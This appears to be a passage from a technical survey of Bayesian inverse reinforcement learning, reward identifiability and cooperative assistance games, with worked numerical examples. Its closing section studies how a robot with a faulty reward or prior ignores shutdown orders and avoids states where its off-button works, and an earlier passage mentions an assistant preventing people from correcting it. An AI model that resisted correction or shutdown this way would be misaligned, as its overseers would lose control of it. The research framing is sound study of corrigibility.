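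*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave an ambiguity that matters in another. When rewards are linear in features, this ambiguity depends on which differences between feature totals the available courses of events can produce. On the original map, taking the short way rather than the long way adds 0.081 to the discounted time at Goal and 0.9 to the discounted time in Mud. On the longer map, it adds 0.1539 and 0.9. Each map tests only one combination of the two weights, but the maps together determine both.

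Cao and colleagues ask when observing behaviour in two environments is enough to recover a reward that depends on both state and action. They consider two agents with the same reward function but different transition probabilities or discount factors. By Theorem 1, an observer of one environment cannot detect a change in the reward if it has the form u(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) u(s′) for some function u. To be undetectable in both, the change must have this form for each environment's transition probabilities and discount factor, though u may differ between them. If this is possible only when u is constant for at least one environment, the observer can recover the reward up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues expect this condition to hold if the actions have sufficiently varied effects in the two environments.

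The two muddy maps don't satisfy the condition, because the walker has only one real choice on each. They are enough in the example above because it has only two unknowns. Observing a less patient walker with the same tastes would also be enough. With γ = 0.8, the choice on the original map depends on 0.128w − 0.8θ, which again separates w from θ.

Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are nearly the same, small errors in the observed frequencies cause large errors in the inferred reward. With 100 walks on the original map and 100 on the longer one, the estimate of w = 10 has a standard error of about 2.2. If the second map instead differs from the original only by a diversion that sends one walker in ten the long way through an extra dry cell, w can still be identified in principle, but the standard error from the same number of walks is about 19. Reducing it to 2.2 would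 take roughly 80 times as many walks.

A single environment can also be enough if we restrict the reward. Suppose the reward depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic. Call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them. By Cao and colleagues' condition, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. On a grid where the walker may stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, every cell is linked to its neighbours, so the condition holds. Now suppose the cells are coloured like a chessboard and the walker has to move at every step. Each move then leads to a cell of the other colour, so no link connects the two colours. We can add c to the reward of every white cell and subtract c/γ from the reward of every black cell without changing any choice.

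Ending the process after a fixed number of steps can also help identify the reward, if the reward stays the same throughout and the observer knows the value of the final state. The agent's last choice then reveals differences in immediate reward directly, because no further choices follow. Cao and colleagues prove that this can determine the whole reward up to a constant, provided that the agent can reach every state and has sufficiently varied routes. In their example with three states, seven steps are enough. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers rewards that may change at every step, in which case behaviour leaves one number undetermined for each state at each step. It chooses among the remaining rewards by assuming a simple structure, such as sparsity.

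### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply Bayesian IRL to a language model and argue that they can reduce the ambiguity in stages. They treat the prompt as the state and the model's reply as the action, in a process that ends after one step. Since there is no next state, potential shaping can't arise. The reward of a reply is θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of features that a fixed language model computes from the text. The prior gives every weight in θ the same normal distribution, centred on zero.

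The data are pairs of replies to the same prompt. One comes from the original model and the other from an "expert" version that reinforcement learning has trained to avoid toxic language. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward for this training, so Bou and colleagues know what the audit should find. They assume that the expert's reply o⁺ is preferred to the original model's reply o⁻ with probability

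1 / (1 + exp(−α θ · (φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the Boltzmann formula for two options, with α in place of β. Bou and colleagues fix α in advance, which sets the scale of the reward by assumption.

The training method partly supports this model. It rewards low toxicity and penalises the expert for departing from a reference model. If the reference is the original model and training reaches its optimum, the expert's probability for each reply is the original probability times exp(R/κ), divided by a constant for the prompt, where κ is the strength of the penalty. An observer shown both replies without labels should then use exactly the Bradley–Terry formula, with α = 1/κ, to judge which came from the expert. The constant for the prompt cancels, so the pairs cannot show whether replies to one prompt are better overall than replies to another.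 *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) finds the same gap for agents whose change in behaviour is exactly a Bayesian update. Their behaviour determines the relative rewards in each context, but not the baseline.

Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior with an independent normal distribution for each weight. They divide the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. Their main measure of ambiguity is the logarithm of the determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which falls as the posterior's volume shrinks. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama models with one and eight billion parameters.

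| Measure | 1B, single round | 1B, five rounds | 8B, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the reward favours the expert's reply | 76.0% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Chance of ranking a non-toxic text above a toxic one | 0.795 | 0.832 | 0.916 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 | −1285 |

For the smaller model, the log-determinant fell sharply while accuracy on pairs hardly changed. Bou and colleagues conclude that the sequential procedure made the reward more identifiable rather than just improving the fit.

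A posterior can shrink to zero volume without resolving the ambiguity. On the original muddy map, the posterior for w and θ collapses onto a line as we observe more walks. Its area goes to zero and its log-determinant to minus infinity, but w remains as uncertain as the prior made it. The log-determinant combines the directions that the data determine with those they don't.

An approximate posterior that treats the weights as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty about them. Suppose w and θ have normal priors with standard deviations of 5 and 2, and we see 1,000 walks on the original map. The exact posterior is concentrated along a sloping line in w and θ, and its standard deviation for w is about 4.9. The best approximation that treats w and θ as independent can't represent that line, so it covers only a small region around one point on it and gives w a standard deviation of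 about 0.4. With more walks this standard deviation falls towards zero, even though the walks never determine w.

The comparison between one round and five has another weakness. With exact inference, processing the same pairs together or in five batches gives the same posterior. If the single round used all the pairs, the difference between the two results must come from the approximation or its optimisation. If it used only a fifth of them, the extra data in the five rounds would have narrowed the posterior anyway, in the directions that were already identifiable.

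The drop of 701 in the log-determinant is also spread over 2,048 weights, one for each number the 1B model uses to represent a text, so the standard deviations shrank by only about 16% on average. The 8B model uses 4,096 numbers, so its lower log-determinant does not show that its reward is more identifiable. If the weights of both models started with a variance of 1, their standard deviations fell by an average of 20% in the 1B model and 15% in the 8B model.

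Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty about a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. This is largely because the model is linear, so the variance of the reward grows with the size of the features. Still, when they inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance separated the affected texts from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier's own scores did little better than chance.

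The paper's most convincing evidence comes from training the original 1B model on the average inferred reward from each round. With the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as that of a model trained on the true reward. The later rewards were therefore good enough for this task. But training used the same kind of prompts and the same method that had produced the expert, so any other reward that led to the same behaviour under those conditions would also have passed the test.

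The ambiguity grows if we allow for other influences on the choice. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a person's choice between two options as depending on the difference in reward, how much attention the person pays to that difference, and a default leaning towards one option. Suppose someone picks A over B 70% of the time, which gives log odds of 0.85. If the person is fully attentive, A may be better by 0.85 with no default leaning, or B may be better by 1 with a default leaning of 1.85 towards A. The paper proves that any reward can fit any comparison probabilities between 0 and 1, given a suitable set of defaults, so neither a prior nor more data of the same kind can recover the reward without further assumptions.

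Repeating the inference with a different prior can reveal such ambiguity. On the original muddy map, raising the upper limit on w changes the inferred mud penalty however many walks the observer sees. With the longer map added, raising the limit makes no difference once the observer has seen enough walks.

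## Acting under uncertainty about the reward

Someone who has inferred a posterior over rewards may have to act while it is still wide. Suppose a helper has watched the walker and must choose a route for the walker. The helper wants to maximize the walker's return but does not know the mud cost. The best choice depends on whether the helper can expect to learn more before the walk ends.

### Planning with the mean reward

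If nothing more can be learned, the helper should plan as if the average reward function were the true one. The proof by Ramachandran and Amir takes one line. For a fixed policy π, value is linear in the reward, so V^π(s, R) = w(s, π) · R, where the weights w(s, π) don't depend on R. Averaging over the posterior gives

E[V^π(s, R)] = w(s, π) · E[R] = V^π(s, E[R]).

A policy's expected value is therefore its value under the mean reward, so an optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected value in every state. This argument assumes that the policy is fixed in advance. If the helper could change its behavior after learning something about R, the time spent in each state would also depend on R, and the average of the product would no longer be the product of the averages.

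We can apply this to the two observers who saw the walker take the long way once. One had a uniform prior over the mud costs 0, 1 and 3. The other, whom we call the sceptic, gave these costs prior probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

| | Uniform prior | Sceptic's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Mean mud cost after one walk | 2.06 | 0.87 |
| Expected return, short way | 6.25 | 7.32 |
| Expected return, long way | 7.29 | 7.29 |
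| Best choice | long | short |

The best route changes at a mud penalty of 0.9, which lies between the two means. Two helpers with the same evidence and aim would therefore choose different routes.

The helper should average the reward, which is not always the same as averaging the parameter θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the theorem for the mean of θ, which is correct when the reward is linear in θ, as in their examples. Suppose instead that θ is the logarithm of the mud cost, and that the cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 3. A helper that used the mean of θ would act as if the cost were 0.55 and go through the mud, but the mean cost is 1.55, so it should go round.

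The scale of each possible reward function also matters. Suppose the mud cost is equally likely to be 0, which makes the short way better by 0.81, or 1.5, which makes the long way better by 0.54. The helper should then take the short way. Doubling every reward under the second hypothesis and halving β leaves the walker's behaviour unchanged, but it makes the long way better by 1.08 under that hypothesis, so the helper should take the long way instead. The choice therefore depends on the prior on β and the size of the rewards.

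### Other measures of loss

Ramachandran and Amir claim more than the argument above establishes. Their theorem states that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected p-norm of the loss for every p. They define the loss of a policy π as a list with one entry per state, V*(s, R) − V^π(s, R). Its p-norm is the sum of the entries for p = 1, the square root of the sum of their squares for p = 2, and the largest entry for p = ∞.

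The claim is true for p = 1. No entry is negative, so the expected norm is the sum of the expected entries, and the mean-reward policy minimizes each expected entry. For larger p, the printed proof's step from smaller expected entries to a smaller expected norm is invalid.

A second starting cell on the muddy map, Start 2, gives a counterexample. From Start 2, the short way leads through the same mud, and the long way has three dry cells instead of two. The long way becomes the better route from Start 2 when the mud cost rises above 1.71. If the mud cost is 0 or 3 with equal probability, its mean is 1.5, so the mean-reward policy goes round from Start and through the mud from Start 2. The table compares this policy with one that goes round from both cells.

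| Policy | Losses if θ = 0 | Losses if θ = 3 | Expected norm, p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round from Start, through from Start 2 | 0.81 and 0 | 0 and 1.16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Round from both | 0.81 and 1.54 | 0 and 0 | 1.17 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The second policy loses more in total, but all its losses fall under the same hypothesis. Under the 2-norm and the maximum, two losses that occur together contribute less than their sum, so these norms favour this policy. The error makes little practical difference to someone who wants the highest expected return, because that return is a weighted sum over starting states and the argument for p = 1 applies to it.

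### The mean or the most probable reward

The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error in the rewards, and the posterior median minimises the expected absolute error. Ramachandran and Amir prefer these estimates to the most probable reward, because the posterior usually has several peaks and the highest may not be representative.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, favor the most probable reward instead of the mean. They argue that the mean averages over the entire space of rewards, including infinitely many under which the expert's actions would have been wrong. These rewards can shift the mean so much that its optimal policy differs from the expert's. They don't shift the most probable reward in this way because it is a single point.

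Their example is a chain of five states with γ = 0.9. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always takes it to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between, so the best policy is to head right from every state. The observer sees the expert do this, knows the three middle rewards, and infers the two at the ends, which lie between 0 and 1. The most probable reward leads to the expert's policy, but the posterior mean leads to a policy under which the agent stays at the left end once it gets there. If a step left from that end leaves the agent in place, staying there forever has a value of 1 under the true reward, and heading right has a value of 2.14.

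The prior in this example favors the most probable reward because the prior peaks exactly at the true values. Choi and Kim say its mean also equals the true values, but truncating its two normal distributions at 0 and 1 moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54. Still, with a uniform prior, the most probable reward again gave the expert's policy, and the mean reward did worse than before.

In decision theory, the mean-reward policy has the highest expected return given the posterior, so finding that policy absurd is a reason to question the posterior. Suppose the observer knows the expert's whole policy and is certain that the expert never makes mistakes. Every reward that remains possible then makes that policy optimal. Their mean does too, because a policy is optimal when the reward satisfies a set of linear inequalities, and averaging preserves these. The mean reward can contradict the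 expert's policy only if the behaviour model allows the expert to make mistakes. If the result looks unreasonable, the likely cause is a β that is too low.

Acting on the most probable reward has two defects of its own. First, it ignores how much the helper loses if that reward is wrong. If the mud cost is 0 with probability 0.55 and 3 with probability 0.45, the helper assumes a cost of 0 and wades through the mud, for an expected return of 6.89. Going round would give 7.29. Second, it depends on how we write the parameter. Suppose the posterior density of the mud cost θ is exp(−θ). This is highest at θ = 0, so the helper wades. The density of log θ is proportional to θ exp(−θ), which is highest at θ = 1, so the helper goes round. The mean of the mud cost is 1 under both parameterizations.

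Choi and Kim also compared the methods on grids with 576 and 1,024 cells, divided into square regions, each with one unknown weight. The methods inferred the reward from ten walks of 50 steps. The table shows how much return, measured by the true reward, is lost by acting on the inferred reward.

| Grid and number of weights | Mean, uniform prior | Most probable, uniform prior | Mean, true prior | Most probable, true prior |
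|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 weights | 1.38 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24, 144 weights | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 32, 64 weights | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32, 256 weights | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The most probable reward did better in seven of the eight comparisons. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the exact posterior mean and a correct behaviour model as well as the true prior. In these comparisons, a sampler estimated the means, and the behaviour model allowed for mistakes although the experts acted optimally. The results are a good reason to prefer the most probable reward when sampling is slow and the expert is reliable, since it also takes much less computation to find.

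### Avoiding bad outcomes

By taking the short way, the sceptic gains only 0.03 in expected return over the long way and accepts a 19% risk of losing 1.89. Many people would decline that gamble. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that sees an unfamiliar object on the road and should treat it as a hazard. A robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern needs much less caution.

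The most cautious approach is to plan for the worst reward that fits the evidence, but this can make an agent avoid anything unfamiliar. Brown and colleagues look for a compromise with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. At level α, the CVaR of a policy is its average return over the worst 1 − α of cases. They choose the policy that maximises

λ E[return] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[return],

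where λ runs from 0 for complete caution to 1 for planning with the mean. With α = 0.9, the worst tenth of the sceptic's cases all have a mud cost of 3, so the CVaR of the short way is 5.4. The long way is worth 7.29 in every case. The sceptic should now go round unless λ is above about 0.985.

A computer can solve this problem efficiently. We describe a policy by the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state, so that its return under each sampled reward is linear in these numbers. CVaR can be written as

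CVaR_α[X] = max_σ { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) },

which turns the whole task into a linear program. Brown and colleagues report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. The simpler measure called value at risk, the return that a policy reaches with probability α, ignores how bad the remaining cases are, and finding the policy that maximises it is NP-hard.

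In one test, a factory's machines age through four stages, and in each stage the factory can replace parts or do nothing. The cost of doing nothing is low on average but has a long tail that grows with age. The mean-reward policy never replaces anything. The fully cautious policy sometimes replaces parts in the second and third stages and always does in the last. Policies in between have slightly lower expected returns but do much better in the worst cases.

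A weakness of this objective is that its choice can depend on differences between rewards that behaviour cannot reveal. For example, subtracting 1 from every reward under the hypothesis that mud is harmless leaves the walker's behaviour unchanged but lowers every return under that hypothesis by 10. The sceptic's worst cases are then those with harmless mud, where the short way is worth −1.9 and the long way −2.71, so the most cautious choice becomes the short way.

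Brown and colleagues' second version avoids this problem by applying CVaR to the difference between a policy's return and the demonstrator's, so the constant cancels. They compared the versions on a grid of white and red cells, where the only demonstration stayed on white cells. The mean-reward policy took a shortcut through red cells. The CVaR policy based on plain returns still crossed one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty. The CVaR policy based on differences avoided red cells.

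### Choosing what to observe

A helper may also be able to watch more walks before acting. If the sceptic could learn the mud cost first, the expected return would rise from 7.32 to 7.70. For the helper with the uniform prior, it would rise only from 7.29 to 7.37, because going round is already very likely to be right. The sceptic therefore has more reason to look for more evidence.

Active inverse reinforcement learning lets the observer choose where the next demonstration starts. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the start with the greatest expected information gain, which is how much the observer expects the demonstration to reduce the entropy, or uncertainty, of some unknown quantity. The best start therefore depends on which quantity the observer wants to learn about.

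The table shows this for an observer with a uniform prior over the mud costs 0, 1 and 3, β = 2, and one observed action. All figures are in bits.

| Where the walker starts | Uncertainty about the next action | Information about the mud cost | Information about the best route from Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Start 2 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Mud | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

An observer who wants to know the mud penalty should watch the walker at Start 2, but one who only needs a good route from Start should watch it at Start. In Mud, both actions have the same effect, so the walker has no reason to prefer either. This makes its next action hardest to predict there, but it also makes watching it there useless.

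An earlier method chose starting states by this last kind of uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" cell that the agent can't leave. The earlier method kept choosing the jail as the starting state and learned nothing from the demonstrations, while their own methods found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

Their main method, PAC-EIG, is designed to find a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that, according to the posterior, its return is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The method draws samples of Q* from the posterior. For each sample, state and alternative action, it labels the current policy's action as at least as good as the alternative, worse by less than ε(1 − γ), or worse by more. If no action loses more than ε(1 − γ), the discounted losses along a walk add up to at most ε. The method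 then simulates demonstrations from each possible start and picks the start expected to give the most information about the labels.

Bajgar and colleagues prove that as long as no policy meets the PAC condition, some state offers an expected gain of at least

δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|).

The initial uncertainty is finite, so the process must end. This is the first such guarantee for demonstrators who make mistakes. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it implies about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In practice the method needs far fewer. On a 10 by 10 grid with two possible starting states, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the condition with ε = δ = 0.1 after about 50 single observed actions. On a grid where a walk could start anywhere, an older method that looks for states with a high risk of large losses did about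 as well.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In all these methods the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching. A person who wants help has a reason to act differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a game between a human and a robot, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Later authors often call such games assistance games. The game consists of

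(S, A_H, A_R, T, Θ, R_θ, P0, γ),

where A_H and A_R are the actions of the human and the robot. Chance first draws a state and a value of θ from P0, and only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state and act, and T gives the probabilities of the next state given both actions. Both receive the same reward, R_θ. The robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, so it gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it.

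We can solve the game by imagining a coordinator who knows only what both players know. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that specifies an action for every possible θ. The game then becomes a single-agent partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden states are the |S| · |Θ| pairs (s, θ). In a general game of this type, the hidden state would also have to include each player's private history, but here θ is the only private information.

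The office-supplies example shows why the human may teach the robot. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior on θ. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A human who ignores the robot makes two of the preferred item, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot knows that people usually behave this way.

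| Human makes | Human's items are worth | Robot makes | Robot's items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If the human made two staples, the robot's posterior would be uniform between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and the robot would make only staples. Making one of each instead loses the human 0.02 but prevents this, for an overall gain of 4.08. Making one of each is better than making two staples if its total of 51 exceeds 92(1 − θ), which happens when θ is above 41/92. By symmetry, it is better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each throughout this range and the robot expects the human to do so. About 11% of people would then make one of each to teach the robot, and the average total over all values of θ would rise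 from 69.0 to 69.3.

The benefit can be larger in richer tasks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person steering a robot on a grid with several rewarding areas. A person who only maximised reward went to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A person who took the robot's learning into account also visited another rewarding area. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot made significantly better decisions after this second kind of demonstration. The demonstrations worked best when the robot assumed the person was moderately rational, because perfectly rational behaviour looks the same under many rewards.

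The reduction to one decision maker is exact but takes a lot of computation, because the coordinator chooses among |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| combinations at each step. With two actions for each player and 20 possible values of θ, this is about two million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to search over only the |A_R| robot actions. The human knows θ and the state, so once we fix how the robot will respond to each human action, we can compute the human's best action directly for every θ. The same method works for a Boltzmann-rational human, as long as the action values take the robot's future responses into account.

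Malik and colleagues applied it to a kitchen where the human wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). Both recipes use meat, so a cook who wants soup can show the robot this by starting with tomatoes. In larger problems of this kind, the solutions included human actions that were inefficient in themselves but gave the robot more information.

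### Waiting for instructions

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study a game in which the human eventually reveals the whole reward function, at a time the assistant can't influence. Until then, the assistant learns nothing about the reward. They prove that the assistant should balance the mean reward it collects in the meantime against the average, over possible reward functions, of the best return it could still achieve from the state it ends up in.

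If the human reveals the reward at each step with probability p, this becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. The assistant maximises

R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*_R(s)]

with the discount factor (1 − p)γ.

Suppose an assistant can cut down a hedge, which is irreversible. With probability 0.6 the owner would value the open view at 2 per step, and with probability 0.4 would value it at −2 per step because of the lost privacy. The standing hedge is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. The mean reward for an open view is 0.4 per step, so an assistant that would learn nothing more should cut. Cutting now has an expected value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If the owner gives instructions with probability p at each step, waiting for them is worth 0.9 × 10.8p / (0.1 + 0.9p), which is larger than 3.6 whenever p is above 1/18, or about 5.6%.

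Turner and colleagues mention a danger in valuing options too highly. An assistant that shares its environment with people may keep its options open by preventing them from correcting it. Their model excludes this danger by assuming that the assistant can't affect when people correct it.

### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only with about ten or twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) approximately solved one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The reward parameter θ is the complete plan. Both players gain 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

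PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it stopped placing them. Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that the rewards were too noisy for PPO to learn to predict the plan and act on its prediction at the same time. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict the probability of each block type in each cell of the plan, as well as the person's next action. A tree search then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of assistant actions. The predictions replace the posterior, but the network learns them from simulated games instead of applying Bayes' rule to a likelihood.

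The table gives results with a simulated person and houses that the assistant hadn't seen in training.

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

The choice of simulated person matters because the assistant learns from it how to interpret actions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one simulated person to maximise reward with some randomness, which is close to the Boltzmann model. It finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and it predicted their actions very poorly. Simulated people that imitated recordings predicted well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning, and an assistant trained with it also helped real people, who needed significantly fewer actions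 than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. If the assistant built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, the assistant removed the other excess blocks.

### Learning over many rounds

A human and an assistant who meet repeatedly could also learn to work together without an agreed model of each other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for this case. In each round, the human sees the current θ, which may change from round to round, and acts. The assistant sees only this action and responds, and then both see the reward.

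An action is worth taking as a signal only if the assistant understands it, so the two policies have to be chosen together. Ten values of θ and five actions for each player already give about 30 billion pairs of policies. To avoid searching them all, we can treat each pair as a menu that assigns one assistant response to each human action. The human picks the best item on the menu for the current θ. A new item adds less to a long menu than to a short one, and because of these diminishing returns, an efficient algorithm can come close to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe they are not.

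The average shortfall from this 63% shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4) over T rounds if the players learn separately. If they agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, it shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2). Making the shortfall ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many rounds with the code, and about 10,000 times as many without it.

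### Games that one action can solve

At the other extreme, a single action sometimes reveals the goal. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot who have stacked two blocks and each have one more to place. The human wants either both blocks beside the stack (the wide shape) or one beside it and one on top (the tall shape). Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

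A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as if building alone. Someone who wants the wide shape would then always place the next block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape would do so half the time, since either order works. If the robot's prior probability that the human wants the wide shape is b, seeing a block placed at the side raises it only to 2b / (1 + b), however rational the human is. With b = 0.2 this is 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. The robot also completes the tall shape if the human starts on top, so a human who wants the wide shape cannot get it.

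Lazarski and Fisac's robot instead assumes that the human anticipates how this simpler robot would respond, including its occasional mistakes. With b = 0.2 and a rationality coefficient of 1 for the simpler robot, a human who wants the tall shape expects 1.76 from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side. The top is better because it leaves the simpler robot in no doubt. A human who wants the wide shape expects 0.68 from the side and −0.24 from the top. A fully rational human would therefore choose the side only for the wide shape, so the robot can be certain of the goal after one action, whatever its prior. Starting on top and starting at the side are equally good for someone building alone, but here they reveal the goal because the human is communicating.

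They prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game if each goal has its own set of best first actions, with no overlap, and the human loses no reward by signalling the goal. The calculation takes no longer than planning with a known goal. However, the certainty holds only in the limit. The stronger the robot's prior against the wide shape, and the fewer mistakes the human expects from the simpler robot, the smaller the differences in value, and the more exactly the human has to act on them. Avoiding overlap also requires at least as many human actions as goals. The Minecraft game has about 20,000 actions and 10^400 goals, so an assistant there has to learn the plan gradually.

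## When the prior or the behaviour model is wrong

Most of the results so far assume that the prior gives the agent's true reward some probability and that the behaviour model describes how the agent chooses. In practice both assumptions are usually false to some degree. Applying Bayes' rule does not reveal when they are false, because it only compares the hypotheses with one another.

### A true reward outside the prior

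If the prior gives the true reward a probability of zero, no behaviour can raise it, and the remaining hypotheses share all the probability.

Suppose the walker's true mud cost is 2, but the observer allows only 0, 1 and 3, with equal prior probabilities. The observer's β of 2 is correct. This walker goes through the mud on 12% of walks, so a typical record of 50 walks contains 6 through the mud and 44 round it.

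| Mud cost | Predicted share of walks through the mud | Divergence from the true behaviour | Posterior after 50 walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 1.23 | 0.0000 |
| 1 | 46% | 0.26 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.11 | 0.9995 |

The observer is almost certain of a false value. The third column gives the KL divergence, averaged under the true action probabilities. As the data grow, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, even if that divergence is large. A small change in the true cost can also move the posterior a long way. For example, the observer infers a cost of 1 when the walker's true cost is 1.7, but 3 when it is 1.9.

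On the original map the error is harmless, because the long way is best whether the cost is 2 or 3. On a map where the long way has four dry cells instead of two, the long way is worth 5.90. The short way is worth 6.30 to the real walker, but the observer values it at 5.40 and so will wrongly recommend the long way.

The observer could notice the problem by comparing the predicted frequencies with the record. If the cost were 3, fewer than one record in a thousand would contain six or more walks through the mud. But an observer who also infers β may not see this mismatch. A cost of 3 with β = 1.05 predicts exactly the recorded share of walks through the mud, so the observer would conclude that the walker hates mud and is careless.

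### Why a helper may ignore correction

In the cooperative games described earlier, a robot that is uncertain about the reward has a reason to accept correction, because a person who says "stop" tells it something about what they want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the robot can lose this reason if its model contains an error.

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The human recommends an action, and the robot then decides for itself. In one case in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. Even if this robot learns θ perfectly from the human's advice, it will take the risky action, because it expects 2 or 54 from it and only 1 from the safe one. When θ is 1, the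 risky action is actually worth −50, a value the robot does not consider possible.

The robot is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of cases, and these cases contribute −2.5 to the average result. Even with the best possible results in the other 95%, the average is −1.05. Adding a shutdown option worth 0 after the risky action doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to use it.

The average becomes positive if the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway, which yields 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the states in which the button works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot shut down at once. Carey also tries giving the robot a reward equal to what it would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the button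 slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises that reward, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

In Carey's worked example the error is in the reward function, but Carey remarks that a wrong prior causes the same problem. Suppose the robot has the right reward function and gives θ = 1 a prior probability of p. The robot is about to take the risky action when the human orders a shutdown. Whether θ is 0 or 1, the human gives the wrong order one time in 200, so the shutdown order multiplies the odds of θ = 1 by 0.995 / 0.005 = 199. Carrying on is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, so the robot obeys only if the posterior odds of θ = 1 exceed 2/50. It therefore ignores the order if p is below about 1 in 5,000. A second order with an independent chance of error lowers this threshold to about 1 in a million. If p is zero,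 no number of orders will stop the robot.

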